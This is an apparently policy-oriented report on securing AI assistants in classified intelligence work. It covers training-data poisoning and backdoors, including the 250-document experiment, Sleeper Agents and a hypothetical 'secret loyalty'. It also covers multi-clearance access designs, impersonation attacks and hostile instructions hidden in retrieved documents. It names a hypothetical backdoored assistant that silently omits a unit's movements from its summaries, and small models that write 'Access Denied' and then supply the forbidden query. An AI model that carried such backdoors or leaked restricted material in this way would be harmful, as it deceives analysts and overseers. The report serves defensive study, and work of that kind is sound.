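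A complete model can also arrive tampered with. Anyone can alter an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and upload the result under a plausible name. An intruder could also replace the supplier's weights with altered ones before they reach A.

Attackers can also compromise the software around the model, which is a more familiar risk. Over Christmas 2022, some people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, also received a malicious package that copied files from their machines. Model files can carry malicious code too. Many developers have saved weights in Python's *pickle* format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file carries out those instructions, so a malicious file can run a program of the attacker's choice as soon as an engineer opens it.

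### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of how much poisoned data an attacker needs to compromise a model. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply an implausible amount of text.

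To test this, the team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each size had runs with about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The team repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. This crude backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured this by *perplexity*, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

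The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. This held even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The pattern also held when a half-trained model learned to switch from English to German at a trigger, and it held for fine-tuning, the stage that A carries out itself. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. If this carries over to A's reports, a given number of planted passages would be about as dangerous in an archive of a million reports as in one of 100,000.

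Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to notice, and probably one of the easiest to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the team did not test data theft, and that its largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The figure of 250 therefore gives little idea of what it would take to make a model play down one country's troop movements. Nearly a year later, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a mathematical account of how the effect of poison changes with scale, still used gibberish and a switch to French as its test behaviours.

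Other follow-up work makes the threat look more practical. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two studies from the same year. One found that poisoned pages can get into realistic web-collection pipelines, and the other found that the trigger does not have to appear in the training data. The paper also shifts the focus from chatbots to agents, where a backdoor would cause an action instead of text.

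It is less clear whether later training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German, at rates that varied for reasons they could not identify. But Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that backdoors deliberately trained into models survived safety training. A buyer cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to remove backdoors from a model it has bought.

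### What each check can miss

The May 2025 joint guidance on AI data security covers the data used to train, test and operate AI systems. New Zealand's NCSC, one of the agencies behind the guidance, describes it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) as general best practice, with a focus on sensitive and mission-critical data. The guidance does not set a test that models must pass before they are allowed on classified networks.

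*Provenance records* list where each item of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. If a model misbehaves, engineers can use the records to find the likely source and remove everything else that came from it. But even a complete and honest record may not show that a web page was already poisoned when it was collected. Buyers often cannot get such records. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel write in *Threat Modeling for AI* that developers increasingly build on other people's datasets and trained models with little or no view of how their suppliers made them. They add that buyers have no process for measuring the risk they inherit.

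A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character changes the hash. A *digital signature* also shows who vouched for the file. RAND recommends both for datasets and model code, and Banerjee and Aarne want operators to keep checking that the weights in use match the approved version. These measures protect strongly against a swap in transit, but not against poison that was already in the training data when the supplier signed the weights. They also help less during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

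A *bill of materials* lists a system's components, including its base model, datasets and software libraries. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a defence organisation can look up which of its systems contain it. The supplier decides what to include, so the list may be incomplete, and the leading AI companies do not publish their training data. The list also does not reveal flaws that nobody has found yet.

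Safe file formats solve the problem of model files that run code when loaded. A file in *Safetensors*, a format from the company Hugging Face, holds only the weights and a short description of their layout, so loading it runs no code from the file. The format does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Some models also come with separate program files, which A would have to check in the usual way.

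Classified networks use scanners, alongside diodes and content filters, to check incoming files for malicious code. These scanners can miss code that is packaged in an unfamiliar way. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face's public site. The site's scanner had not flagged them because their makers had compressed and damaged the files in an unusual way. Such scanners also check only for malicious code, so they would pass a poisoned model whose file contains none.

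Filtering poison out of training data is difficult because there is so little of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through must plant 250,000. At the average document length in the 2025 experiment, those make up 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the total. If the filter also wrongly rejects 1% of good text, the developer loses a trillion tokens. They also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

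RAND also lists differential privacy as a protection against poisoning, because it limits the influence of any one record. The limit weakens quickly for groups of records, as it did for the 20 reports about one informant. With ε = 1, 250 planted documents could change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, so the guarantee places no practical limit on their combined influence.

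Behavioural testing means giving the finished model inputs and checking its outputs for anything odd. It can expose a bias that shows up everywhere, but a backdoor stays hidden until someone happens on the trigger. If the trigger is three words in a particular order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a machine testing 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Banerjee and Aarne consider such tests unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. They are more hopeful about methods that examine the weights directly, which can often find backdoors that behavioural testing misses. These methods require access to the weights, which commercial suppliers guard closely.

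The worst case in Banerjee and Aarne's report is a *secret loyalty*, where a model advances an attacker's interests across all kinds of tasks, without a trigger that defenders could find. They judged that the models of the time were not capable of this but might be in the near future.

### Why isolation does not help

Classified networks have no open connection to the internet, which makes it much harder for an attacker to send commands to a model or receive files from it. But a backdoor can still work, because it comes in with the model's weights and its trigger can arrive in the material the assistant reads. If the trigger is a phrase, an adversary could say it on a telephone line that A intercepts, and the assistant might then leave one unit's movements out of its summaries. A firewall would not detect this, because no data would leave the network.

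Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, worked similarly. It carried its instructions with it, so it could damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. A backdoor also lasts longer than hostile instructions in a retrieved document, which affect the model only while that document is in its context. Isolation can even delay repair, since a replacement model has to go through the same import checks as the original.

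### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government argued that one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, might itself commit sabotage. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked the company to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic kept them because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and believed existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

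The department believed that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In a supporting memorandum, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model could contain backdoors.

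Anthropic challenged both designations. In the California case, it gave evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The government did not rebut this evidence. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also ruled that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law before her, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

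The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The relevant law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's control of training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes.

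The majority was right that whoever trains a model greatly influences how it behaves, even if the model is later isolated. But this is equally true of every other supplier. The government's concession in California implies that the department has no better grounds for ruling out a hidden flaw in the models that replaced Claude than in Claude itself.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and supplied the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).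 Two days later the court had not decided, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, and the California ruling remains in force.

Replacing Claude took longer than planned. The department had ordered its removal within 180 days of 5 March, or by the start of September. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department confirmed only in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Accounts conflict on when the Maven system stopped using Claude. Vincent reports that Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But La Nación's *Es oficial* cites people familiar with the matter who told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that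 the Pentagon had used it until about a week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the delay shows how hard it is to remove a model once it is part of a larger system.

The department now buys from several companies, which protects it if one withdraws, loses its approval or falls behind. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that this could also guard against tampering, because staff could use one company's model to check another's work. That should help when the flaw is confined to one company. But the companies collect much of the same public web and use many of the same software libraries, so one set of poisoned pages or one compromised library could affect several of their models. The department also has to check each additional model's weights before importing them.

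## Serving users with different clearances from one model

Agency A wants agency B's analysts to use its assistant without learning anything from compartment X. But A fine-tuned the model on Top Secret/X reports, and the analyst asking about the missile battery has only a Secret clearance. Blocking her access to the reports does not remove what the model's weights retain from them.

A can deal with this in two ways. It can keep X material out of the calculation that produces her answer, so no wording of her question can draw it out. Or it can leave the material in and rely on the model to withhold it, which makes the model a trusted subject in Bell and LaPadula's terms. Some designs fall between the two.

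| Design | Is X material in the calculation of B's answer? | What keeps it from B |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each label | No | B's model never trained on X |
| An adapter for each compartment | No | The server does not load the X adapter |
| Two balanced models (DOMBA) | Yes, in one of the two | A formula limits what one model can contribute alone |
| Refusal by role | Yes | The model's learned behaviour |
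| A keyed model | Yes, but scrambled | B does not have the key |
| Permission-checked retrieval | No, if the model never trained on X | The search skips documents that B may not read |

### A model for every label

The simplest design is to train a separate model for each label, using only documents that holders of that label may read. The guarantee is strong because B's model was never trained on X, but it depends on correct labels. If someone files an intercept as an ordinary Secret report, B's model will learn from it.

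The main obstacle is the number of models, since ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations at each classification level. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a separate expert network for each combination of job role and NATO level. Even four roles and five levels, counting unclassified, require 20 experts. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

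Separate models are also less useful, because each has less text to learn from. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) measured this loss using recipes, with each of ten kinds of dish as an access level. On new recipes of a permitted kind, the separate models had a perplexity of 27.9, against 15.6 for one model trained on everything (lower is better). In an agency, the loss would vary more between access levels, because a Top Secret model can also train on Secret documents. Users with the fewest approvals, such as B's analyst, would get the weakest model.

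AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* presents a cheaper method, GRAM, which uses a single training run to approximate several models trained on differently filtered data. It works during a model's original training, which A leaves to its commercial supplier.

### Adapters that the server loads by clearance

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of a model has a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights, W. LoRA replaces W with W + UV, where U might be 4,096 × 16 and V 16 × 4,096. U and V together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

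A could therefore keep one copy of a commercial model and train an adapter for each compartment. When a user asks a question, the server looks up the user's approvals and loads only the matching adapters. It would not load the X adapter for B's analyst.

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 21 websites standing in for compartments. They gave a model the first half of a document from an adapter's training data and measured its perplexity on the second half. A separate program chose the adapters that seemed most relevant to each document.

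| Base model | Best single adapter | Best two adapters, mixed | Correct adapter withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 588 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 34.8 | 28.2 |

Withholding the correct adapter made every model much worse at completing the documents, as an access control should. But for three of the four models, mixing in a second adapter hurt performance more than withholding the correct one. The test put mixtures at a disadvantage because each document belonged to a single website. Even so, an analyst approved for several compartments needs the adapters for those compartments to work together.

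*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of combining adapters for users with access to more than one subject. *Activate* runs all of a user's adapters and averages their effects, *Merge* combines the adapters' weights in advance, and *Union* trains a new adapter on the combined data. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B short factual questions and compared its accuracy for users with access to the right two subjects and users without it. Accuracy was 59 percentage points higher for authorised users with Union. The gap was 20 points with Activate and 18 with Merge, because the combined adapters interfered with each other and gave authorised users worse answers.

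Union brings back the problem of too many adapters. Compartment X is in half of the 1,024 possible combinations, so removing one X report after a spill could mean retraining 512 adapters. With one adapter per compartment, A would retrain just one, which Fleshman and colleagues found up to 80 times more efficient than retraining on all the data. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations than the maximum. They also acknowledge that their approach does not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. A classification system with levels, compartments and release lists is such a hierarchy. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) avoids the extra training by combining the adapters' responses according to how closely each adapter's documents match the question. On two datasets, this did at least as well as the leading methods of mixing adapters.

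The guarantee for adapters is nearly as good as for separate models. Jayaraman and colleagues prove that every answer comes only from the base model and the adapters the user may use, provided the server correctly identifies users and matches them to adapters. They also propose an audit in which an inspector logs in with different approvals and uses membership inference to work out which adapter is in use. With one adapter loaded, the best test on each of their five datasets had an AUC of at least 0.99. The audit would expose a server that loads the wrong adapter, but not an X report that someone had put into the Secret adapter's training data.

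### Balancing two models against each other

Segal and colleagues wanted to keep the benefit of training on all the data. Their method, DOMBA (double model balancing), divides the access levels into two groups and trains one model on each. The two models produce every answer together, and a token gets a high probability only if both models assign it one. If only one model has learned a secret, the other's low probability suppresses it.

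For each possible next token *t*, DOMBA divides the probability that a model gives it by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities for all tokens. The result is a relative probability, *r*. DOMBA then combines the two models' values with a function *f* that stays close to the smaller one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

**p(t) = f(r₁(t), r₂(t)) / Σₛ f(r₁(s), r₂(s))**

The sum runs over every token *s*. The function *f* can be the minimum or the harmonic mean, 2r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is never more than twice the minimum. An ordinary average would not work, because one model could reveal a secret by itself if it gave that secret a high probability.

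Suppose the next word must be a day of the week. The first model has learned from the intercept and gives Tuesday 70% and every other day 5%. The second has not, and gives each day about 14%. An ordinary average would give Tuesday 42%. DOMBA, which uses the minimum, gives it about 20%. Some information still leaks, because an analyst who asked the question several hundred times could notice that Tuesday came up too often.

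Segal and colleagues prove a limit on this remaining leak. When *f* is the minimum, a token's relative probability can exceed its value in either model by at most a factor that depends on how much the two models differ on average. No other way of combining the two models can guarantee a smaller factor. In the example, the factor is 1.38.

To serve a group of approved users, engineers fine-tune the model that has not seen the group's documents, so that both models are more likely to produce the contents of those documents. The tests used the recipes and a set of film reviews in which each of 50 films was an access level. In one attack, the attacker tried to distinguish secret ingredients or cast members from ordinary ones. A score of 0.5 means the attack did no better than guessing.

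| Model | Perplexity: recipes | Perplexity: films | Attack score: recipes | Attack score: films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Separate model for each access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | – | – |

DOMBA was almost as useful as the unprotected model and much safer, although the film score shows that it still leaked some information. The base model was a 2018 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, which the researchers chose because it had not been trained on text about the films. Running two models for every answer also takes more computation.

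The more serious problem for an agency is the assumption that it can split its access levels into two groups with no secrets in common. If both models have learned a secret, both will favour it and the formula gives no protection. A's reports quote one another, and one informant's reporting may appear in several compartments, so A might be unable to make such a split. The researchers also did not test the formula for users who hold several approvals.

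### Training or steering a model to refuse

A cheaper design uses a single model with access to everything. Engineers tell it who is asking and what that person may see, and instruct or train it to refuse to reveal the rest.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this with databases, where there is a definite right answer. They gave a model a question, a user's role and a policy listing the tables and columns that each role could read. The model had to write a database query or refuse. They grouped one set of policies by length, with averages of about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters, and reported these rates of wrongly granted access:

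| Design | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with worked examples in its prompt | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| One model writes the query and a second checks it | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| One model, fine-tuned on permission decisions | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper also reports that the two-model design correctly refused 97.4% of forbidden requests under long policies, which is hard to reconcile with a 33% leak rate. The trend is clearer, as the combined score for correct refusals fell with longer policies in all three designs. These were small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, and current models would probably do better. Some of the smaller models tested wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the forbidden query.

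The researchers checked the models' answers with an ordinary program that compared each query with the policy. An agency has no reason to give a language model a decision that such a program can make. Intelligence reports are harder to handle this way because prose has no columns for the program to compare with the policy.

*Steering* changes a model's internal calculations while it writes. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that stating a user's permissions in the prompt shifts these numbers mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. For each permission level, PERMIT learns a correction along a few directions and applies it as the model writes its answer.

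PERMIT was tested on questions about medical-system records, with the restricted details already in the model's context. With no rules, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B leaked restricted information in about 97% of cases. Rules in the prompt cut this to 9% for Llama but only to 42% for Qwen. The better version of PERMIT cut it to zero for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen, with little or no loss of accuracy on permitted facts. When users pretended to be administrators, Llama leaked 14% of the time with rules in the prompt and 1% with PERMIT.

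*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steers the model's hidden state towards a typical state for the user's department and away from those of other departments. If the hidden state is too far from the permitted one, the system refuses to answer. Three models had violation rates of 0.5% to 0.9% in ordinary use, but impersonation attacks succeeded 8% to 10% of the time. At 10%, someone who tried 20 different attacks would have an 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The violation rate counts restricted terms, so it could miss a reply that gives away the intercept without using any, such as one that says the missile battery left on Tuesday night.

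Neither steering method offers a formal guarantee, and Sun and colleagues recommend theirs as an addition to existing access controls. It suits that role well, since steering could reduce accidental leaks when, for example, B's analyst may see all but one paragraph of a document. Steering is weak as the only barrier between her and compartment X, because a determined user can keep looking for wording that defeats it.

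### Unlocking knowledge with a key

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, which hide restricted knowledge in the arrangement of the weights. Each model has a key that lists swaps between small components in different layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The file runs as an ordinary public model until the software uses the key to make the swaps, which rearrange the same weights into a model with the restricted knowledge.

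The developer first trains both arrangements on public text so that the public one depends little on the movable 5%. It then fine-tunes only that 5%, in the keyed arrangement, on the restricted data. A penalty discourages changes in the public model's behaviour.

In one test, a model with 180 million parameters learned 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key but none without it. When the researchers attacked the public version by training it on half of the biographies, it recalled none of the other half. Applying up to 90% of the correct swaps also recovered almost nothing. Training the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20 added about 5% to the computation, and a tiered model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one on public text.

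These results are promising, but the largest model tested had only 650 million parameters, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof. Fine-tuning also leaves traces in the weights that let a simple detector partly identify which components belonged to the movable set, though not how to rearrange them.

A also could not add the method to a commercial model, because it does not work on models that have already been trained. In the version with several keys, each higher key unlocks everything the lower keys do. This suits Secret and Top Secret, but not compartments X and Y, where neither group may read the other's material.

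The design is meant for weights that a developer gives away. B's analyst only sends questions to A's server, which could withhold an adapter from her as easily as a key. A key would be more useful if A wanted to give ally C a copy of the weights with the X material locked inside. C would then hold that material permanently, protected by a scheme that a later attack might break.

### Checking permission before retrieval

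Permission-checked retrieval uses a model trained on no classified data to write the answers. When an analyst asks a question, the search system also receives her clearance, approvals and nationality, and searches only documents whose labels allow her to read them. According to Özgür and Uygun, most vector databases, which find passages by similarity of meaning, already support such filters.

For B's analyst, the search would find the satellite report and the newspaper story but not the intercept. The assistant could tell her that the site was empty on Wednesday, and could not mention Tuesday night. But A would have to use the commercial model as supplied, not its own fine-tuned version.

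The check also has to follow a fixed rule. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, finds a sharp divide between fixed permission checks and filters that use a learned model to judge what a user should see. A learned filter can make mistakes, and a cleverly worded question can get past it, so an agency that uses one is again relying on a model to withhold secrets.

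Even a perfect check controls only which documents reach the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker can hide instructions in a document with a low classification, which the system will then retrieve without breaking any access rule. These instructions cannot extract an intercept that is in neither the model's context nor its weights, but they can distort the answer or make the model misuse any tools it controls.

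American defence and intelligence agencies already use this design. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes companies that build permission-controlled document libraries around commercial models. One, Ask Sage, had 14,000 government teams subscribed in April 2026. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs another, shares Aalok Mehta's worry that "compartmentalization goes out the window" when a single model has learned everyone's secrets.

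Retrieval also fits the way agencies already work. It uses the labels that documents carry, and a security official can inspect the rule that compares those labels with a user's approvals. A new report becomes available as soon as the system indexes it. An agency can also change its commercial model without repeating any classified training.

A model that relies on retrieval lacks the broad familiarity with the material that comes from training. Fleshman and colleagues note that each of their adapters learned from more than 50 million tokens on average. A context of one million tokens could hold only 2% of that. Retrieval also depends on the search finding the right passages. Models tend to give more weight to text at the start and end of a long context, and reading more text slows the answer. Segal and colleagues add that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's writing style,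 terminology or specialist knowledge.

The loss is greatest when no single document contains the answer. A model trained on A's archive might learn the pattern in the ministry's telephone changes, but a search would return only a few reports about individual telephones, none of which describes the pattern. How large the loss is in practice is unknown, because neither Fleshman and colleagues nor Segal and colleagues compared their methods with retrieval on the same task.

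A can combine designs. Both teams regard retrieval as compatible with their methods, so A could use retrieval for everyone and reserve an adapter trained on X for its own X-approved analysts. B's analyst would get the unmodified commercial model and the Secret documents. A would still have to guard the adapter as Top Secret/X.

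## Deployment: authorising the system and protecting its weights

Whichever design agency A chooses, it may not switch the assistant on until a senior official has formally accepted the risk of running it. This acceptance is called an *authorisation to operate* (ATO), and the official who grants it is the authorising official. The US Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), now in its second version, explains how to apply the process to AI.

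### Who approves what

The guide divides an AI system into the model and the *infrastructure layer*, meaning the servers, storage, networks and security software that host it. Only the infrastructure needs an ATO. Its owners judge how much harm a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability would do, choose security controls to match, and have an assessor check them. The model goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, which produces evidence for the infrastructure's file: where the model came from, how its developers trained it, what software it contains, and the results of scans and tests. The authorising official then makes one decision about the whole package.

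This makes it easier to change models. Adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new ATO, although the official can insist on one and the guide advises it if the risk has changed. The department's leaders want new models to be available quickly. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Hegseth that includes a "model parity" requirement, under which the newest commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release.

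Scans provide only partial evidence of security because they find known flaws in software but miss backdoors in the weights. The Tailoring Guide says there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough. If the team cannot fix a serious flaw, the official may refuse approval, or accept the risk and record it in a plan for later repair. The guide is mostly advice. Each part of the department may apply it in its own way, and systems already running do not have to comply.

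### What the guide leaves undecided

The guide "does not delve into classification differences", adding only that systems handling compartmented intelligence must follow existing defence and intelligence policies. Those policies may cover more than is publicly known.

The guide advises A's authorising official that both the infrastructure and the model should control the flow of information, but it does not specify which label to enforce on weights trained on several compartments. It also does not specify whether a Top Secret/X model may answer questions from Secret users at B, or whether training the model on a new compartment changes the risk enough to need a fresh ATO. Two officials could follow the guide and reach opposite decisions about the same model. This also weakens *reciprocity*, the practice of accepting another organisation's test results to avoid repeating the work, because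 B's official could accept A's file without learning what A had assumed about labels.

The guide's advice on aggregation comes closest to addressing the problem. It tells teams to discuss the risk with the authorities who classify the data, and to review the system's outputs at least whenever its authorisation is up for renewal, in case the system belongs in a more sensitive category. That review might well show that the assistant's summaries had become more sensitive than anyone expected, but by then B could have been reading them for a year or more.

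Under Australia's Information Security Manual, an organisation's own chief information security officer can authorise systems up to Secret, while the head of the Australian Signals Directorate or a delegate authorises Top Secret systems. Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, began replacing formal accreditation in 2023 with an approach called Secure by Design, which makes each programme's own team responsible for the risk throughout the system's life.

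### An authorising official's objections

A leaked Army memo gives a rare public view of this process. It concerns the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield platform that gathers data from many military systems and shows it to soldiers on tablets. A team that was led by the defence company Anduril and included Palantir built the prototype. In the memo, dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that it had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

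The Defense Post reports that any authorised user of the prototype platform could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and that misuse might leave no trace. Some applications from other companies had not completed the Army's security assessment. One had 25 severe flaws in its code, and three that were still under review had more than 200 each. Chiulli told the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. The platform in effect had no ban on reading up, so one stolen login would have opened everything. Without logs, the Army could not have worked out afterwards what the thief had seen.

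The Army and the companies did not deny that the problems had existed. *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, called the memo part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports that he also said most of the problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement could be true and still not address Chiulli's concern about the whole NGC2 prototype, including the other companies' applications.

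Garciga has a point, because an authorising official's job is to find such flaws in a prototype. But the only evidence for the fixes is what the people responsible for them have said. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials said that every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews, and that monitoring tools had automatically isolated one that behaved oddly. Those measures address the faulty code, but none of the officials quoted said whether a soldier's clearance now limits what the soldier can open. The lack of such a limit was the more serious finding for anyone trying to keep compartments apart. The Army has asked for $4 billion for the system in fiscal 2027.

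### Newer rules

Ten weeks after the second version of the Tailoring Guide, the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (2025) to replace the framework on which the guide is based. The department criticised the old framework for relying on "static checklists and manual processes". The new one has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and aims to replace occasional assessments with automated monitoring that keeps an authorisation up to date. That should suit models, which change often. But automated monitoring detects only what it has been set up to detect, so it would not flag an answer that gave B information from compartment X unless A had first defined what such an answer looks like.

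The announcement does not mention AI or what will happen to the guide. The guide is evidently still in use, because a department instruction that took effect in September 2026 relies on it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction allows teams writing proprietary software to use only AI tools that meet the guide's requirements and have formal security approval. The guide's advice is therefore now mandatory for AI tools used to write proprietary software.

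Congress has also required the department to adopt a security policy for all its AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) signed in December 2025, gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to do so. The policy must address tampering, data leakage, hostile instructions hidden in inputs, and the copying of models, among other threats. A report on the department's existing practices was due to the armed services committees by 31 August. Neither document appears to be public, though the committees may have received the report privately.

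*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explicitly includes model weights in what contractors must protect. The department has to write a security framework covering theft, tampering, insiders and poisoned data, then make it binding through its purchasing rules. The strictest tier should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for its most sensitive networks. The section sets a deadline for a progress report but not for the framework, and it requires the department to weigh security against how much it would slow AI down.

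The framework is supposed to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. The Pentagon suspended that scheme's next phase in July 2026 (Lyskawa, *DOD Halts Cybersecurity Program Phase Over Cost, Alignment*, 2026), and in October a task force was still proposing remedies for its long-standing problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Neither section of the act mentions compartments or release limits, so neither closes the gap in the Tailoring Guide.

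### From the data centre to the drone

The risk to the weights depends heavily on who has physical access to the machine that holds them. In a classified data centre, those people are A's own vetted staff, behind guards and locked doors. The main danger is that one of them becomes disloyal. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor with administrator access when he copied large numbers of documents from the National Security Agency's networks in 2013.

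In a government cloud, a company's employees maintain the machines. A defence agency provisionally authorises the company's service, and A's official then grants an ATO that relies on that work. This saves A much effort, but A has to trust checks it did not make. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems holding sensitive unclassified data. American escorts supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge what they were doing. Microsoft then stopped the practice.

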